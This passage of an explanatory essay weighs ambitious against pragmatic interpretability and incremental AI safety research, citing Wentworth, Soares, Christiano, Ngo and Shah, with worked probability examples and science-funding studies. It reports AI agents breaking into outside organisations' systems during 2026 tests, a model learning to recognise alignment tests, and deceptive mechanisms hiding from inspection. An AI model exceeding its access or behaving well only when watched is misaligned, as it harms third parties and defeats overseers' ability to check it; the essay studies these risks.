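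That follows only if people need to be nearly certain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a deceptive mechanism, and that the mechanism is equally likely to be anywhere in the network. If researchers examine half of the network perfectly and find nothing, the chance falls to about 5%, which is far from a guarantee but only about half the original risk. If they examine 99% of it, the chance falls to about 0.1%. The all-or-nothing view becomes much more plausible if deception tends to end up in whatever part people can't examine.

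The results since 2025 also count against the older view that reverse-engineering a model is of little use until it is nearly complete. People with very incomplete knowledge of a model corrected a misleading safety test, traced a strange behaviour to its source and built monitors that now run in a commercial product. But someone who holds the older view could reply that little of this was mechanistic interpretability, even by the DeepMind team's own definitions. A successful probe doesn't show that partial reverse-engineering is useful.

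Better evidence comes from the few cases where partial reverse-engineering itself contributed. Circuit tracing confirmed why Opus 4.6 ignored the rigged calculator, and a sparse autoencoder feature revealed behaviour in Sonnet 4.5 that ordinary testing had missed. But sparse autoencoders gave no reliable advantage in the latest auditing game, where they found features for individual habits, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but not for the motive that linked them. Partial reverse-engineering has been somewhat useful, though so far it has mostly confirmed or added to what people could learn by easier methods.

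Ambitious research may also have helped pragmatic work indirectly. The DeepMind team thinks mechanistic interpretability researchers were the best people to do the Sonnet 4.5 project, even though the result wasn't mechanistic interpretability, because they had experience working with activations and testing competing explanations. If that is right, the ambitious research that trained these researchers deserves some of the credit for the pragmatic successes.

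## Whether incremental safety work can be enough

Some researchers think that no amount of work like the Gemini probes or the steering of Sonnet 4.5 can make advanced AI safe. In their view, reducing the risk of an existential catastrophe requires a principled understanding of how intelligent systems work. This is a much stronger claim than Gao's. He argues that understanding is valuable enough to justify a gamble, but he doesn't argue that everything else will fail.

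The rough argument is that some failures of very capable systems will give people no chance to notice and correct them beforehand. A safeguard that nobody understands may stop working at just that point, and so may all the others like it, so adding more of them doesn't make safety likely. Most of this reasoning comes from two posts that the alignment researchers John Wentworth and Nate Soares published in 2022.

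### Failures that trial and error misses

Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth accepts that this works well in most technical fields, and thinks people will probably survive if it works for AI too. He concludes that anyone who wants to reduce the risk should mostly study the cases where it doesn't work.

Incremental safety work could fail in two well-known cases. An AI's abilities might jump so suddenly that developers have to get the design right the first time, or a deceptive AI might behave well whenever people are watching. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic cases are harder to avoid. He imagines a software executive who rewards developers when fewer error messages reach the management dashboard. The developers soon stop their programs from reporting errors, and customers have as much trouble as before.

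He believes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the same flaw. In RLHF, people rate a model's outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more common. This corrects some faults, but it also favours mistakes that people systematically overlook. This can happen even if the model is neither cunning nor very capable.

People may also not know what to look for. In another of Wentworth's examples, someone asks an AI for a cheap fusion generator, finds that it works perfectly and shares the plans online. They never think to ask whether the design could easily be turned into a bomb. Asking a second AI what to worry about may not help. A medieval lord watching someone make gunpowder would have no good way to choose between an adviser who said the powder would explode and one who said it would reveal distant enemies.

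Leaded petrol is a real example of harm that testing missed. It made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test would have revealed what it did to people over decades. But people eventually discovered the damage and phased out the petrol. A hidden fault can cause an existential catastrophe only if it does something irreversible before anyone finds it, or leaves people unable to respond. Wentworth makes a similar point when he answers the objection that large organisations hide problems all the time and humanity is still here. He says 20th-century technology made it hard to kill everyone. So his argument depends heavily on how powerful AI systems become before people discover their faults.

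Trial and error can also fail at one point without failing altogether. Anthropic's alignment tests stopped being informative when Sonnet 4.5 learned to recognise them, but researchers noticed and partly fixed the problem.

Even if most of the danger comes from failures that trial and error misses, incremental work could still matter a great deal. Suppose trial and error has a 70% chance of working for AI, and people have a 90% chance of surviving if it works and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The total risk is then 34%, and about four-fifths of it comes from the worlds where trial and error fails. But halving the risk in the worlds where trial and error works would reduce the total risk by 3.5 percentage points, while doubling the chance of survival in the worlds where it fails would reduce it by 3. Which to work on depends on how hard each improvement would be, which Wentworth doesn't address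 in his argument.

### The sharp left turn

Soares, in *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge*, comes closest to saying that principled understanding is necessary. He writes from the perspective of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that aligning AI requires a much deeper theory of intelligence. He expects a *sharp left turn*, a point at which an AI's abilities begin to extend far beyond anything it was trained on but its alignment does not.

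His main analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, but people became clever enough to invent birth control. Much of what modern people can do also comes from culture and textbooks, which developed far faster than genes. If an AI similarly gained most of its abilities outside training, developers could no longer count on each round of training to make it better behaved as well as more capable.

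In a companion post, *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares says that working out how to aim a very capable AI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it. He would consider it an enormous advance if someone knew how to build an AI that reliably turned as much of the universe as possible into diamond, which is easy to define as carbon atoms bonded in a particular pattern. Truthfulness is much harder to define because it depends on what the AI's operators believe and on what counts as manipulating them. Soares therefore thinks a plan to make AI truthful assumes a solution to the hardest part of the problem.

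He makes a similar objection to a plan in which developers train a second system to report what the first one knows, so they can correct deception as soon as it starts. He compares this to scanning the brains of mammals as they evolve. Someone might learn to read the visual cortex quite well, then find the scanner of little use when one species invents language and begins to study topology. A second system that kept up would have to be extremely capable too, and people would need a reason to trust its reports.

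Soares wants people to put more effort into interpretability. But he thinks it would solve the central problem only if the tools still worked on difficult concepts after the turn, the AI's design made it possible to aim it at a chosen concept, and people understood it deeply enough to do so. He is sceptical about all three. In the meantime, he expects interpretability to help other plans. His conditions would be hard for even ambitious interpretability to meet, because a complete explanation of today's model might be out of date as soon as the model began to change itself.

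Soares thinks alignment is a problem of normal difficulty that hardly anyone is working on, and he predicts "death by problem not assailed". He says the sharp left turn problem must be solved, but he is only guessing that this will take something like mastery of the subject rather than a few clever ideas. He also warns that his post doesn't contain his full arguments, and that the opponents he imagines in it may be cruder than the real ones.

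One of these opponents is a "fairly straw version" of someone who thinks like Richard Ngo or Rohin Shah. This opponent points out that evolution never tried to make people care about leaving descendants, whereas developers can look for bad behaviour and train against it. Soares replies that he has considered many such clever ideas and can see how they would fail. He doesn't expect much more warning than people already have, so watching today's models can't settle the disagreement. Good behaviour now is weak evidence against his theory, which makes the theory very hard to test before it matters.

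### Prosaic alignment

The opposing tradition goes back to Paul Christiano's *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016). He used "prosaic AGI" to mean AI that can do what people do, built without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works. He put the chance that AGI would be prosaic above 10%, and argued that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of alignment research. The language models of the following decade fit his description fairly well.

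Christiano thought people could start immediately because the alignment proposals of the time barely depended on the design details that were still unknown. Even if the right approach depended completely on one of those details, knowing it in advance would speed up the work by at most a factor of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability of the most likely possibility. If researchers had a 25% chance of guessing the design correctly, working on their best guess would slow them down by at most a factor of four.

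Christiano also replied to researchers, especially at MIRI, who thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. He argued that to show this, they would have to rule out every method anyone might invent, which is as hard as showing that nobody can break into a computer system. He thought no existing argument came close. But if MIRI was right, it would be extremely important to know, because developers who built AGI first couldn't expect to catch up on alignment quickly afterwards, so they would have to coordinate to avoid a catastrophe. A serious attempt to align prosaic AGI would therefore be useful even if it only made clear why the task was impossible.

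This is a good case for working with familiar kinds of AI, but it doesn't show that a collection of partial fixes will be enough. Someone can study prosaic AI and still want a principled solution, and Christiano is an example. In 2016 he thought no alignment method was ready to use. He was pessimistic about a world full of powerful systems trained to maximise something easy to measure, such as a company's profit. Wentworth relies on Christiano's later argument that trial and error can teach an AI to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not to help Bob decide whether to vote for her. Ngo counts Christiano, along with MIRI, among the few people who tried to make fundamental scientific progress.

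Christiano and MIRI also disagreed about what would count as success. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he described MIRI's goal as a guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned intelligence. He wanted only to leave the next generation of intelligences in at least as good a position as humans were in when building them. A programme of partial safeguards could hardly meet MIRI's standard, but it might meet his, because people wouldn't have to solve the problem for every later system.

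Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* goes further in the incremental direction. Karnofsky says he can at least imagine things turning out well even if people handle the problem rather badly. He first describes how developers might build very powerful, roughly human-level systems that are still safe. He admits that it is easy to think of ways his plan could fail, and that it lacks *security mindset*, the habit of assuming that anything that can go wrong will. He expects many readers to find the picture vague and wishful.

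### Whether weak safeguards add up

Christiano told AI Impacts that he was optimistic partly because there are several "saving throws", so if one thing goes badly, another may still prevent a catastrophe. This helps less if the safeguards fail for the same reason.

Suppose there are five safeguards, each with a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe. If they are independent, the chance that all five fail is about 3%. But perhaps there is an even chance that AI turns out to be forgiving, in which case each safeguard works 90% of the time, or unforgiving, in which case each works 10% of the time. Each safeguard still has a 50% chance of working overall, but the chance that all five fail is now about 30%. Using ten safeguards lowers this to 17%, compared with 0.1% if they were independent.

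If no safeguard worked at all in the unforgiving case, as Soares seems to fear, adding more would never lower the risk below 50%. With the less extreme numbers, adding safeguards does make safety likely, though far less so than simple multiplication suggests. Shared weaknesses do matter, but the necessity claim holds only if the safeguards fail together almost completely.

A similar disagreement came up in the discussion of *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply by Max Harms of MIRI to a blogger who had broken the path to disaster into stages and given odds for each. The blogger defended this method by saying that the odds for each stage already assumed that everything earlier had gone wrong, and that even misaligned AI agents arriving without warning wouldn't guarantee everyone's death. The critic agreed that people can sometimes reason in stages, but thought the blogger had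 paid too little attention to how often doing so leads them to wrong conclusions. Imagining how bad things would have to be for all the earlier failures to have happened is much harder than saying that a number takes them into account.

### The exchange between Ngo and Shah

In December 2025, Ngo commented on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, writing mostly about the wider field. He said that large parts of AI safety weren't trying to do the kind of work that could solve misalignment. It sometimes seemed to him that most of the field (at first he said almost all of it) was really trying to write persuasive memos to politicians. It looked to him as though everyone had given up. He thought the many older researchers who had given up at least knew what it would feel like to make progress in understanding intelligence, but he worried that the next generation would abandon that goal without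 ever learning that it existed.

Shah wished Ngo would acknowledge that some people simply believe they can substantially reduce the risk through incremental work. He thought the vast majority of the world's progress comes from such work, so people who think they can succeed that way should generally prefer it. His examples included monitoring chains of thought, AI control, and *amplified oversight*, in which people use AI to help them judge what another AI has done. He thought any of these could be what prevents a catastrophe, though people might not know in advance that they had solved the problem.

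Shah had also contrasted his view with the belief that people must understand intelligence from first principles or everyone dies. Ngo replied that he doesn't believe this. He puts the chance of doom below 50% and accepts that engineering work might reduce it. But he believes people have to attempt something principled for their contribution to be *robustly* positive, and he thinks agent foundations and mechanistic interpretability are roughly the only parts of AI safety that meet this standard. He isn't sure whether RLHF, tests for dangerous capabilities or almost any governance work helps, harms or makes no difference on average. He said that if engineering does reduce the risk, it will be because people are "getting lucky" in a way he would prefer not to rely on.

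Shah thought this couldn't be the real difference between them. He would give any part of the field, including the scientific part, at least a 10% chance of making things worse, so he wouldn't call any of it reliable either. He cared about the expected effect, which he considered substantially positive for incremental work as a whole. If Ngo wanted to avoid anything that might backfire, their disagreement was about how to make decisions under uncertainty and had little to do with AI. Ngo answered that he was probably more willing than Shah to say that even the combined work of many people doing incremental research wouldn't reliably improve things. Shah was still confused about Ngo's position.

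By then Ngo and Shah agreed on more than their first comments had suggested. Ngo said that he had been treating incremental researchers as people who had given up, and that Shah had been treating him as a doomer. Neither was defending the claim that only principled understanding can reduce existential risk.

### Small improvements on a logistic curve

Shah had expected Ngo to be more pessimistic, and his reason is also his best argument for incremental work. He believes that success in complex situations usually follows a *logistic curve*, which is shaped like a stretched S. If *s* measures how favourable the situation is, the chance of success is

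*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˢ)

where *s* is the *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). Every improvement of 0.1 in *s* multiplies the odds of success by about 1.105. The effect on the chance of success is approximately 0.1 × *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* is 50%. Shah gave no figures, but the formula gives these:

| Chance of success at the start | Gain from one improvement of 0.1 | Gain from ten |
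|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 percentage points | 3.3 points |
| 10% | 0.9 points | 13.2 points |
| 50% | 2.5 points | 23.1 points |
| 90% | 0.9 points | 6.1 points |

Someone who thinks the chance of success is neither very high nor very low should therefore expect many ordinary improvements to help. If they put it at 2%, they have much less reason to pursue any one of those improvements and more reason to look for a breakthrough. This is why Shah found it odd that Ngo was relatively optimistic but expected so little from engineering.

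On this curve, small improvements can also add up to a large gain when the chance of success starts low. Starting from 2%, the first ten improvements add only 3.3 percentage points, but forty would raise the chance to about 53%, with the last ten adding nearly 24 points. A long series of small steps could be worth taking even if the early ones seemed useless, provided people had enough time and kept finding new improvements.

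Ngo mentioned that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo is more pessimistic than he is but less sceptical of incremental changes. Kokotajlo had told him that replacing the chief executive of one AI company could change Kokotajlo's estimate of the probability of doom by more than ten percentage points. This is compatible with Shah's curve if Kokotajlo doesn't think the situation is close to hopeless. For example, raising the chance of success from 30% to 40% takes an improvement of about 0.44 on that curve.

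Shah described several situations in which his argument would fail. In one, the outcome is nearly settled but nobody knows which way. Suppose there is a 70% chance that we are in a world where AI is 99% likely to go well, and a 30% chance that we are in one where it is 1% likely to. The overall chance of success is about 70%, which looks like the middle of the curve. But an improvement of 0.1 adds only about 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 2.1 if the 70% described a single uncertain situation. In another, the chance of success looks poor today, but AGI is far enough away for people to do the necessary science first. Shah considered such views rather exotic and doubted that many people held them.

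Soares could also accept the curve but deny that incremental safeguards move anyone along it. If a monitor stops working at the sharp left turn, it doesn't improve the odds of surviving that turn, however useful it was before. Soares and Shah disagree about whether such safeguards are improvements, and the curve only shows how much an agreed improvement is worth.

### Work that may do harm

Shah's argument would also fail if people had almost no ability to tell which changes were improvements. If half of all safety projects raised *s* by 0.1 and the other half lowered it by 0.1, the average effect would be zero. If 60% were helpful, the average project would raise *s* by 0.02, enough to raise a 50% chance of success by half a percentage point. This gain would disappear if each harmful project lowered *s* by 0.15 instead of 0.1.

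Ngo's doubts are mostly about safety work that backfires. In a later post, *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he says the alignment community often adopts strategies that do this. He worries, for example, that one organisation's plan to automate alignment research will speed up AI development, because an automated alignment researcher and an automated capabilities researcher are such similar goals. Wentworth's objection to RLHF is another example, since making models look better could make their flaws harder to see.

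But principled research can backfire too. Soares suspects that people will use interpretability to make AI more capable long before it is good enough to solve the problems he worries about. A reader asked Ngo whether scientific curiosity hadn't got humanity into this position. Ngo answered that early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, whereas deep learning researchers, especially those building ever larger models, had put that aside in favour of results that were easier to measure. He acknowledged that this answer wasn't fully satisfactory, because it is easy to explain the past in a way that suits one's theory.

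Ngo may be right that many safety projects have uncertain effects, but he would need to show that researchers can judge the effects of principled work much better. People already have some idea which incremental projects are more likely to do harm, for example when they compare a project to hide a model's symptoms with a project to detect misuse.

### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Both companies paused some of their training, and OpenAI announced a broader pause in September.

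These incidents show that developers' safeguards didn't reliably keep capable agents within their limits, even in tests the developers had set up themselves. Monitoring was also too slow. In the best-known case, Hugging Face reported the break-in before OpenAI had worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The incidents weaken the case that existing safeguards were already good enough.

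The incidents bear less clearly on the necessity claim. People discovered these failures in time to respond, so the failures are not the undetectable kind that Wentworth describes. In his terms, trial and error can fix them, as long as developers correct the cause and don't merely train their models to stop showing the signs. ARC's returning director finds such hacking more worrying, because he thinks it differs little in concept from an attempted takeover. But even if he is right, the incidents don't show whether better monitoring and containment would stop a more capable system.

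The pauses show that companies will sometimes accept delays when their safeguards fail, but not that the replacement safeguards work. OpenAI said it would resume training only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. A long period without further break-ins would be encouraging, but Soares would also expect such a period before a sharp left turn.

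## How to divide effort between long shots and safer bets

The dispute is mainly about what share of researchers should do ambitious work and what share should do pragmatic work. Hardly anyone wants every researcher to do the same thing. The DeepMind team wants some people to continue with ambitious work, and Gao's supporters value pragmatic work. The right split depends on how much one more person would achieve on each side.

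### Why a likely failure can be worth funding

Gao ends *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* by saying that the point of research is to "make big bets with big payoffs". People usually judge such bets by *expected value*, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, applied this reasoning to Open Philanthropy, the funder he worked for. He compared a $1 million grant that would certainly prevent 500 early deaths with one that had a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise do nothing. Both prevent 500 deaths in expectation, so he considered them equally good. He said his organisation was open to funding work more than 90% likely to fail, and he suspected that a few enormous successes account for much of the good that philanthropy does. His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for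 agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of crucial early research on the contraceptive pill.

Returns like these are *heavy-tailed*, meaning rare, extreme results make up a large share of the total. Suppose that out of 100 projects, 95 achieve nothing, four are worth 10 units each and one is worth 1,000. The average project is worth 10.4 units, but only 0.4 if the best one is excluded. A funder who avoided anything that would probably fail could easily miss the project that produced almost all the value.

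Karnofsky concluded that a funder looking for hits can't insist on strong evidence or expert agreement, because an idea that had both would probably have found money already. Such a funder will often look overconfident and badly informed, and sometimes will be. He recommended asking how important and neglected a problem is, considering the best and worst plausible outcomes, and relying on people who know the subject deeply. But he admitted he didn't know enough about the philanthropists behind past hits to say with confidence what had worked for them.

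It is also hard to tell whether a funder is good at this. If one in 100 of a competent funder's grants is a hit, the funder still has a 37% chance of making 100 grants without one. In *How many hits does hits-based giving get?*, Wildeford (2016) proposed a study of how often the approach succeeds and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out.

AI safety also differs from investing in that its payoff is limited. Shares can rise a thousandfold, but the risk of a catastrophe can't fall below zero. If that risk is 20% and a safer project is certain to reduce it by one percentage point, a long shot that would eliminate the risk is the better choice only if its chance of success is above 5%. A long shot that would halve the risk needs a chance above 10%. The case for a long shot therefore depends as much on its probability of success as on the very large payoff Gao describes, and researchers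 have little basis for estimating that probability.

Small changes in a long shot's estimated chance of success can change whether it looks better than a safer bet. In July 2025, Nanda told Rob Wiblin that he now saw a high chance of a medium-sized benefit from interpretability instead of a low chance of a huge one. This didn't necessarily mean that he thought its expected value had changed. For example, a 60% chance of reducing the risk by two points gives an expected reduction of 1.2 points. A 5% chance of reducing it by 20 points gives 1 point, but a 7% chance gives 1.4, and nobody can reliably tell a 5% chance from a 7% chance in a field this young.

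### Whether riskier grants pay

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compares two funders to study how American life scientists respond when failure is tolerated. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appoints people for several years, lets them change direction and is forgiving if their early work fails. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds defined projects, reviews them more often and is less likely to renew a grant after a failure.

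The economists compared 73 HHMI scientists with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career awards, and weighted the comparison so that the two groups had similar records beforehand. They estimated that an HHMI appointment led a scientist to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers that ranked among the most cited 1%. HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment.

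More hits and more flops are consistent with the scientists taking more risks. But HHMI also gives its scientists generous funding and prestige, and the study can't fully separate their effects from that of HHMI's tolerance of failure. The scientists were also exceptional before HHMI funded them, so a funder who offered the same freedom to everyone might benefit much less.

Risky research may not be worthwhile for the scientist who does it. Jacob Foster, Andrey Rzhetsky and James Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, analysed millions of biomedical abstracts to see whether researchers were studying new chemicals and new relationships between chemicals, or familiar ones. Innovative papers were more likely to have a high impact, but the extra reward didn't make up for the risk of having nothing to publish. Society might still gain from such work, because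 it benefits from a discovery even if failed attempts hurt some scientists' careers. If so, scientists will do too little risky research unless someone makes it safer for them.

Reviewers may also discourage novel research. *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which 142 researchers each evaluated about 15 medical research proposals, randomly assigned from a pool of 150. They gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. The reviewers might have been right, since the experiment measured only their scores and not how the research turned out.

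Reviewers do seem to have some foresight. In *Big Names or Big Ideas*, Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 NIH-funded grants. Proposals that scored one standard deviation worse led to work with about 15% fewer citations, even after adjusting for the applicant's past record. But they could study only funded proposals, and the boldest ones may have been among those rejected.

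These studies give some support to letting good researchers take risks, but they don't show how many should. They also measure success mainly by publications and citations, and an interpretability paper could have thousands of citations without making a catastrophe any less likely.

### What a portfolio is for

People in AI safety who recommend a portfolio of approaches can't be doing so for the usual financial reason. Investors buy shares in many companies so that their total return varies less, and most will accept a slightly lower average return in exchange.

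Someone who only wants to make a catastrophe less likely has no reason to prefer a safe project to a long shot that reduces the risk by the same amount on average. Suppose the risk is 30%. One project would certainly reduce it to 28%. Another has a 10% chance of reducing it to 10% and a 90% chance of doing nothing, so the expected risk is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 30%, which is also 28%. The projects are equally good, even though the second will probably fail.

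A better reason to diversify is that returns usually diminish, because the first people to enter an area take the most promising problems and later arrivals increasingly duplicate one another's work. Another is that different approaches may fail in different cases, so one may catch what another misses. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists this kind of "decorrelated evidence" among the field's strengths.

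Success in one approach can change the value of another. Suppose a set of monitors would remove a third of whatever risk remains. If the risk were 30%, they would reduce it by ten percentage points. If ambitious research had already lowered the risk to 3%, they would reduce it by only one. But the understanding gained from that research could also make each monitor more useful by showing developers where to put it.

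None of this requires individuals to divide their time. A person with a rare talent for reverse-engineering should probably do it full time, as long as enough others work on something else. A commenter on Gao's post thought it was good that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were pursuing complementary approaches, provided both kept publishing their results.

### An invented field of 100 researchers

An example with invented numbers shows why the best choice for one researcher can differ from the best plan for a field. Suppose there are 100 researchers. If *x* of them work on a long shot, they reduce the risk of catastrophe by an expected

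1 − *e*^(−*x*/50)

percentage points. This could describe a programme whose success would remove 20 points of risk, and whose chance of success approaches 5% as more people join. If *y* researchers do safer work, they reduce the risk by an expected

1.2(1 − *e*^(−*y*/20))

points, and the two reductions simply add up.

The first person to join the long shot contributes about 0.02 points, and the first to do safer work contributes about 0.06, or three times as much. It is tempting to conclude that everyone should do safer work. But that work becomes crowded quickly, while the long shot can absorb more people before their contributions shrink. The best split is the one at which moving a person in either direction gains nothing:

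(1/50)*e*^(−*x*/50) = (1.2/20)*e*^(−*y*/20)

Taking logarithms gives *y*/20 − *x*/50 = ln 3. Since *x* + *y* = 100, *x* is about 56 and *y* about 44.

| Researchers on the long shot | Researchers on safer work | Expected reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.19 points |
| 30 | 70 | 1.61 points |
| 56 | 44 | 1.74 points |
| 80 | 20 | 1.56 points |
| 100 | 0 | 0.86 points |

Even with 56 people, the long shot has only about a 3.4% chance of success. So under the best available plan, more than half of the field would still probably achieve nothing.

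If the long shot's chance of success is half as high, the best split becomes 46 to 54. If it is a quarter as high, the best split is 36 to 64. Each halving moves about ten people away from the long shot, and the chance would have to be about 50 times lower before the best split assigned it nobody. Planners who kept the 56 to 44 split when the true chance was half what they thought would lose little, less than 0.02 points out of 1.42.

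The best choice for one more person depends on where everyone else is working. If 80 people work on the long shot and 20 on safer work, a newcomer would do more than five times as much good in safer work. If the split is 30 to 70 instead, the newcomer would do about six times as much good on the long shot. So the DeepMind team could be right that the next researcher should choose pragmatic work even if most of the field should be ambitious, but only if ambitious work already has more than its share of researchers.

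The best split also depends on the size of the field. With these curves, the first 22 people should all do safer work, but in a field of 200, about 127 should work on the long shot. People who remember when AI safety had only a few dozen researchers may therefore favor safer work more than they now should.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the long shot takes longer to become crowded. If its first researcher were worth the same 0.02 points but it became crowded as quickly as safer work, the best split would be 39 to 61. Nobody has measured how quickly ambitious interpretability becomes crowded. One commenter under Gao's post proposed a laboratory that would completely explain one-layer models before moving on to two layers and then four. This plan could occupy many researchers, but if they got stuck on the one-layer models, hiring more might not help much.

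Smooth curves also leave out the possibility that a programme needs a minimum number of people. If this long shot had no chance with fewer than 70, the work of 56 people on it would be wasted, and the other 44 would reduce the risk by only 1.07 points. All 100 would reduce it more by doing safer work, so a compromise isn't always the cautious choice.

### Whether anyone can plan a breakthrough

Such a calculation requires estimating the payoff in advance. Ngo doubts that people can do this for the most important discoveries, such as Newton's and Darwin's, and he thinks this style of planning puts researchers off important science. He also wondered whether the growing influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, had led his generation of safety researchers away from attempting breakthroughs.

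One reader replied that curiosity was a poor guide in such a fast-changing world, because people have to get new decisions right the first time, and that takes explicit reasoning about consequences. But the reader also thought people were very bad at such reasoning. Ngo asked for examples of its success, and the reader's examples included economists' influence on government policy and the game theory behind nuclear deterrence. Ngo found economics the most convincing, but he wasn't sure whether game theory had made nuclear war more or less likely. He said that if people are so bad at this kind of reasoning, they should prefer strategies that don't require much of it.

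Newton and Darwin are famous because they succeeded. Newton also spent years on alchemy, presumably with the same curiosity, and little came of it. His example supports Ngo's claim that people can't recognise a great idea in advance, but it also shows that judging curiosity by famous discoveries makes it look more reliable than it is. Ngo's argument is also of limited use to Gao, who has a plan. Gao has named the payoff he wants and explained why it would make AI safer. If nobody can predict where breakthroughs will come from, that is a reason to support many kinds of open-ended science, not ambitious interpretability in particular.

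Bau argues for curiosity with the story of Galileo and the glassmakers of Murano. The telescope was a commercial product before it was a scientific instrument. Hans Lipperhey, a Dutch spectacle-maker, applied for a patent on one in October 1608. Galileo heard about it the following June, built his own within days, and used Murano glass to raise its magnification from three times to twenty. The Venetian senators doubled his salary because they saw the telescope's military value. He then pointed it at the sky and found moons orbiting Jupiter.

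A reader objected that Galileo had hoped the sky would help answer the great questions of his day. Bau replied that he hadn't meant to recommend "idle random musings", and he added a passage about Copernicus, who had proposed some sixty years earlier that the Earth goes around the Sun. Galileo found that idea compelling. Another reader suggested that people become curious when a definite answer seems possible, and that this was now happening with questions about thinking.

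With that correction, the story fits the DeepMind team's advice better than Bau may have intended. Galileo had an important question, a new instrument that few people had used, and observations that could give a clear answer. Practical work gave him the telescope and much of his income. The team would probably approve, though it might have wanted him to check for results after two weeks.

But the story still counts against a strict demand for usefulness. Bau's revised version keeps the claim that Galileo had no practical reason to look at the sky, and it is hard to see what safety-relevant task a similar project could name today. One commenter on the DeepMind post suggested that in such cases researchers could go without a proxy task if they could explain why one was hard to find and why the work was worth continuing anyway. The team thought this reasonable but agreed that it was a high bar.

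The team's main answer to the argument from breakthroughs is that it expects curiosity-driven science to be over-represented anyway, because many researchers find it the most appealing work. The team accepts that basic science may have heavier tails. Another commenter defended the team's preference for quick tests with the old joke about looking for lost keys under a lamp post. The keys are no more likely to be there, but if they are, you will find them sooner.

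Researchers plausibly choose problems they enjoy, but the science-funding studies found pressures in the other direction, since novel proposals get worse scores and risky projects can leave scientists with nothing to publish. Gao describes a similar problem within ambitious interpretability, where people have little incentive to do rigorous work that looks no more impressive than older results. These pressures may be weaker in AI safety, where researchers can publish on a forum and some funders look for long shots. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question, and the team gives its impression without figures.

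The team is unsure whether ambitious reverse-engineering is overcrowded. It calls this question a fair objection to its argument and finds the answer "pretty hard to tell". Its impression is that most people in the field favour curiosity-driven basic science, only some of which aims to reverse-engineer whole networks. It is more confident that sparse autoencoders had received more investment than their usefulness justified. It also says that researchers can currently have a large impact much more easily by studying reasoning models.

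### Who works on what

The most detailed public figures on how effort is divided come from Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), the third in an annual series. With a few exceptions, it covers work published between the ends of November 2024 and November 2025. It estimates how many people work on many of the research agendas it lists. The estimates are in *full-time equivalents*, so two people who each spend half their time on an agenda count as one.

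The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety* website has a page for each agenda. Its *Reverse engineering* page gives the estimate for the agenda closest to ambitious interpretability. The table also includes *Sparse Coding*, *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) and, for comparison, *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025).

| Research agenda | What it covers | Full-time equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Improving models by optimising their outputs | More than 500 |
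| Reverse engineering | Identifying circuits and testing what they do | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Sparse autoencoders and similar methods | 50–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Simple interpretability tools for safety problems | 30–60 |
| Unlearning | Removing knowledge or abilities from models | 10–50 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | Supervising stronger models with weaker ones | 2–20 |

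At first sight, these figures support the DeepMind team. Between 1.7 and 6.7 times as many people work on reverse engineering as on pragmatic interpretability. The website lists about 30 publications for reverse engineering and more than 40 for sparse coding, but only three for pragmatic interpretability.

However, the comparison depends on how people label the work. Sparse autoencoders began as part of the ambitious programme, but many researchers now use them for practical tasks. If all the sparse coding researchers count as ambitious, and nobody appears in both groups, the ambitious side is 2.5 to 10 times as large as the pragmatic one. If they all count as pragmatic, the ambitious side is 0.6 to 2.5 times as large, so it could be the smaller one.

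Individual papers are also hard to classify. The website lists Anthropic's work on AI agents that audit other models under reverse engineering, although the DeepMind team regards auditing games as a model of pragmatic research. It lists circuit tracing under sparse coding, although Gao counts it as ambitious. The sparse coding category also includes a study of how models recognise familiar people and places, which the DeepMind team supervised and uses to illustrate its approach. The review has separate categories for lie detectors, monitoring concepts inside models and steering them, all of which could count as pragmatic interpretability. The figure of 30 to 60 is therefore probably too low for the kind of work the team has in mind.

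A wider comparison supports Gao. If iterative alignment counts as safer work alongside pragmatic interpretability, reverse engineering has at most about 27% of the people in the three agendas. But most of the people in iterative alignment are on teams that refine commercial models after their initial training. Arb Research puts their number at more than 500, but only "in some sense", and much of their work would presumably happen even if nobody worried about a catastrophe.

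The estimates are also rough. Arb Research says its reviewers aren't specialists in most of the areas and spent only about two hours on each entry. They used public information, so they could easily miss unpublished work inside companies. Nearly all the research they covered came before the exchange of December 2025, so the figures don't show how many people followed the DeepMind team's advice or Gao's. ARC's new commitment to mechanistic explanations came later, in the summer of 2026.

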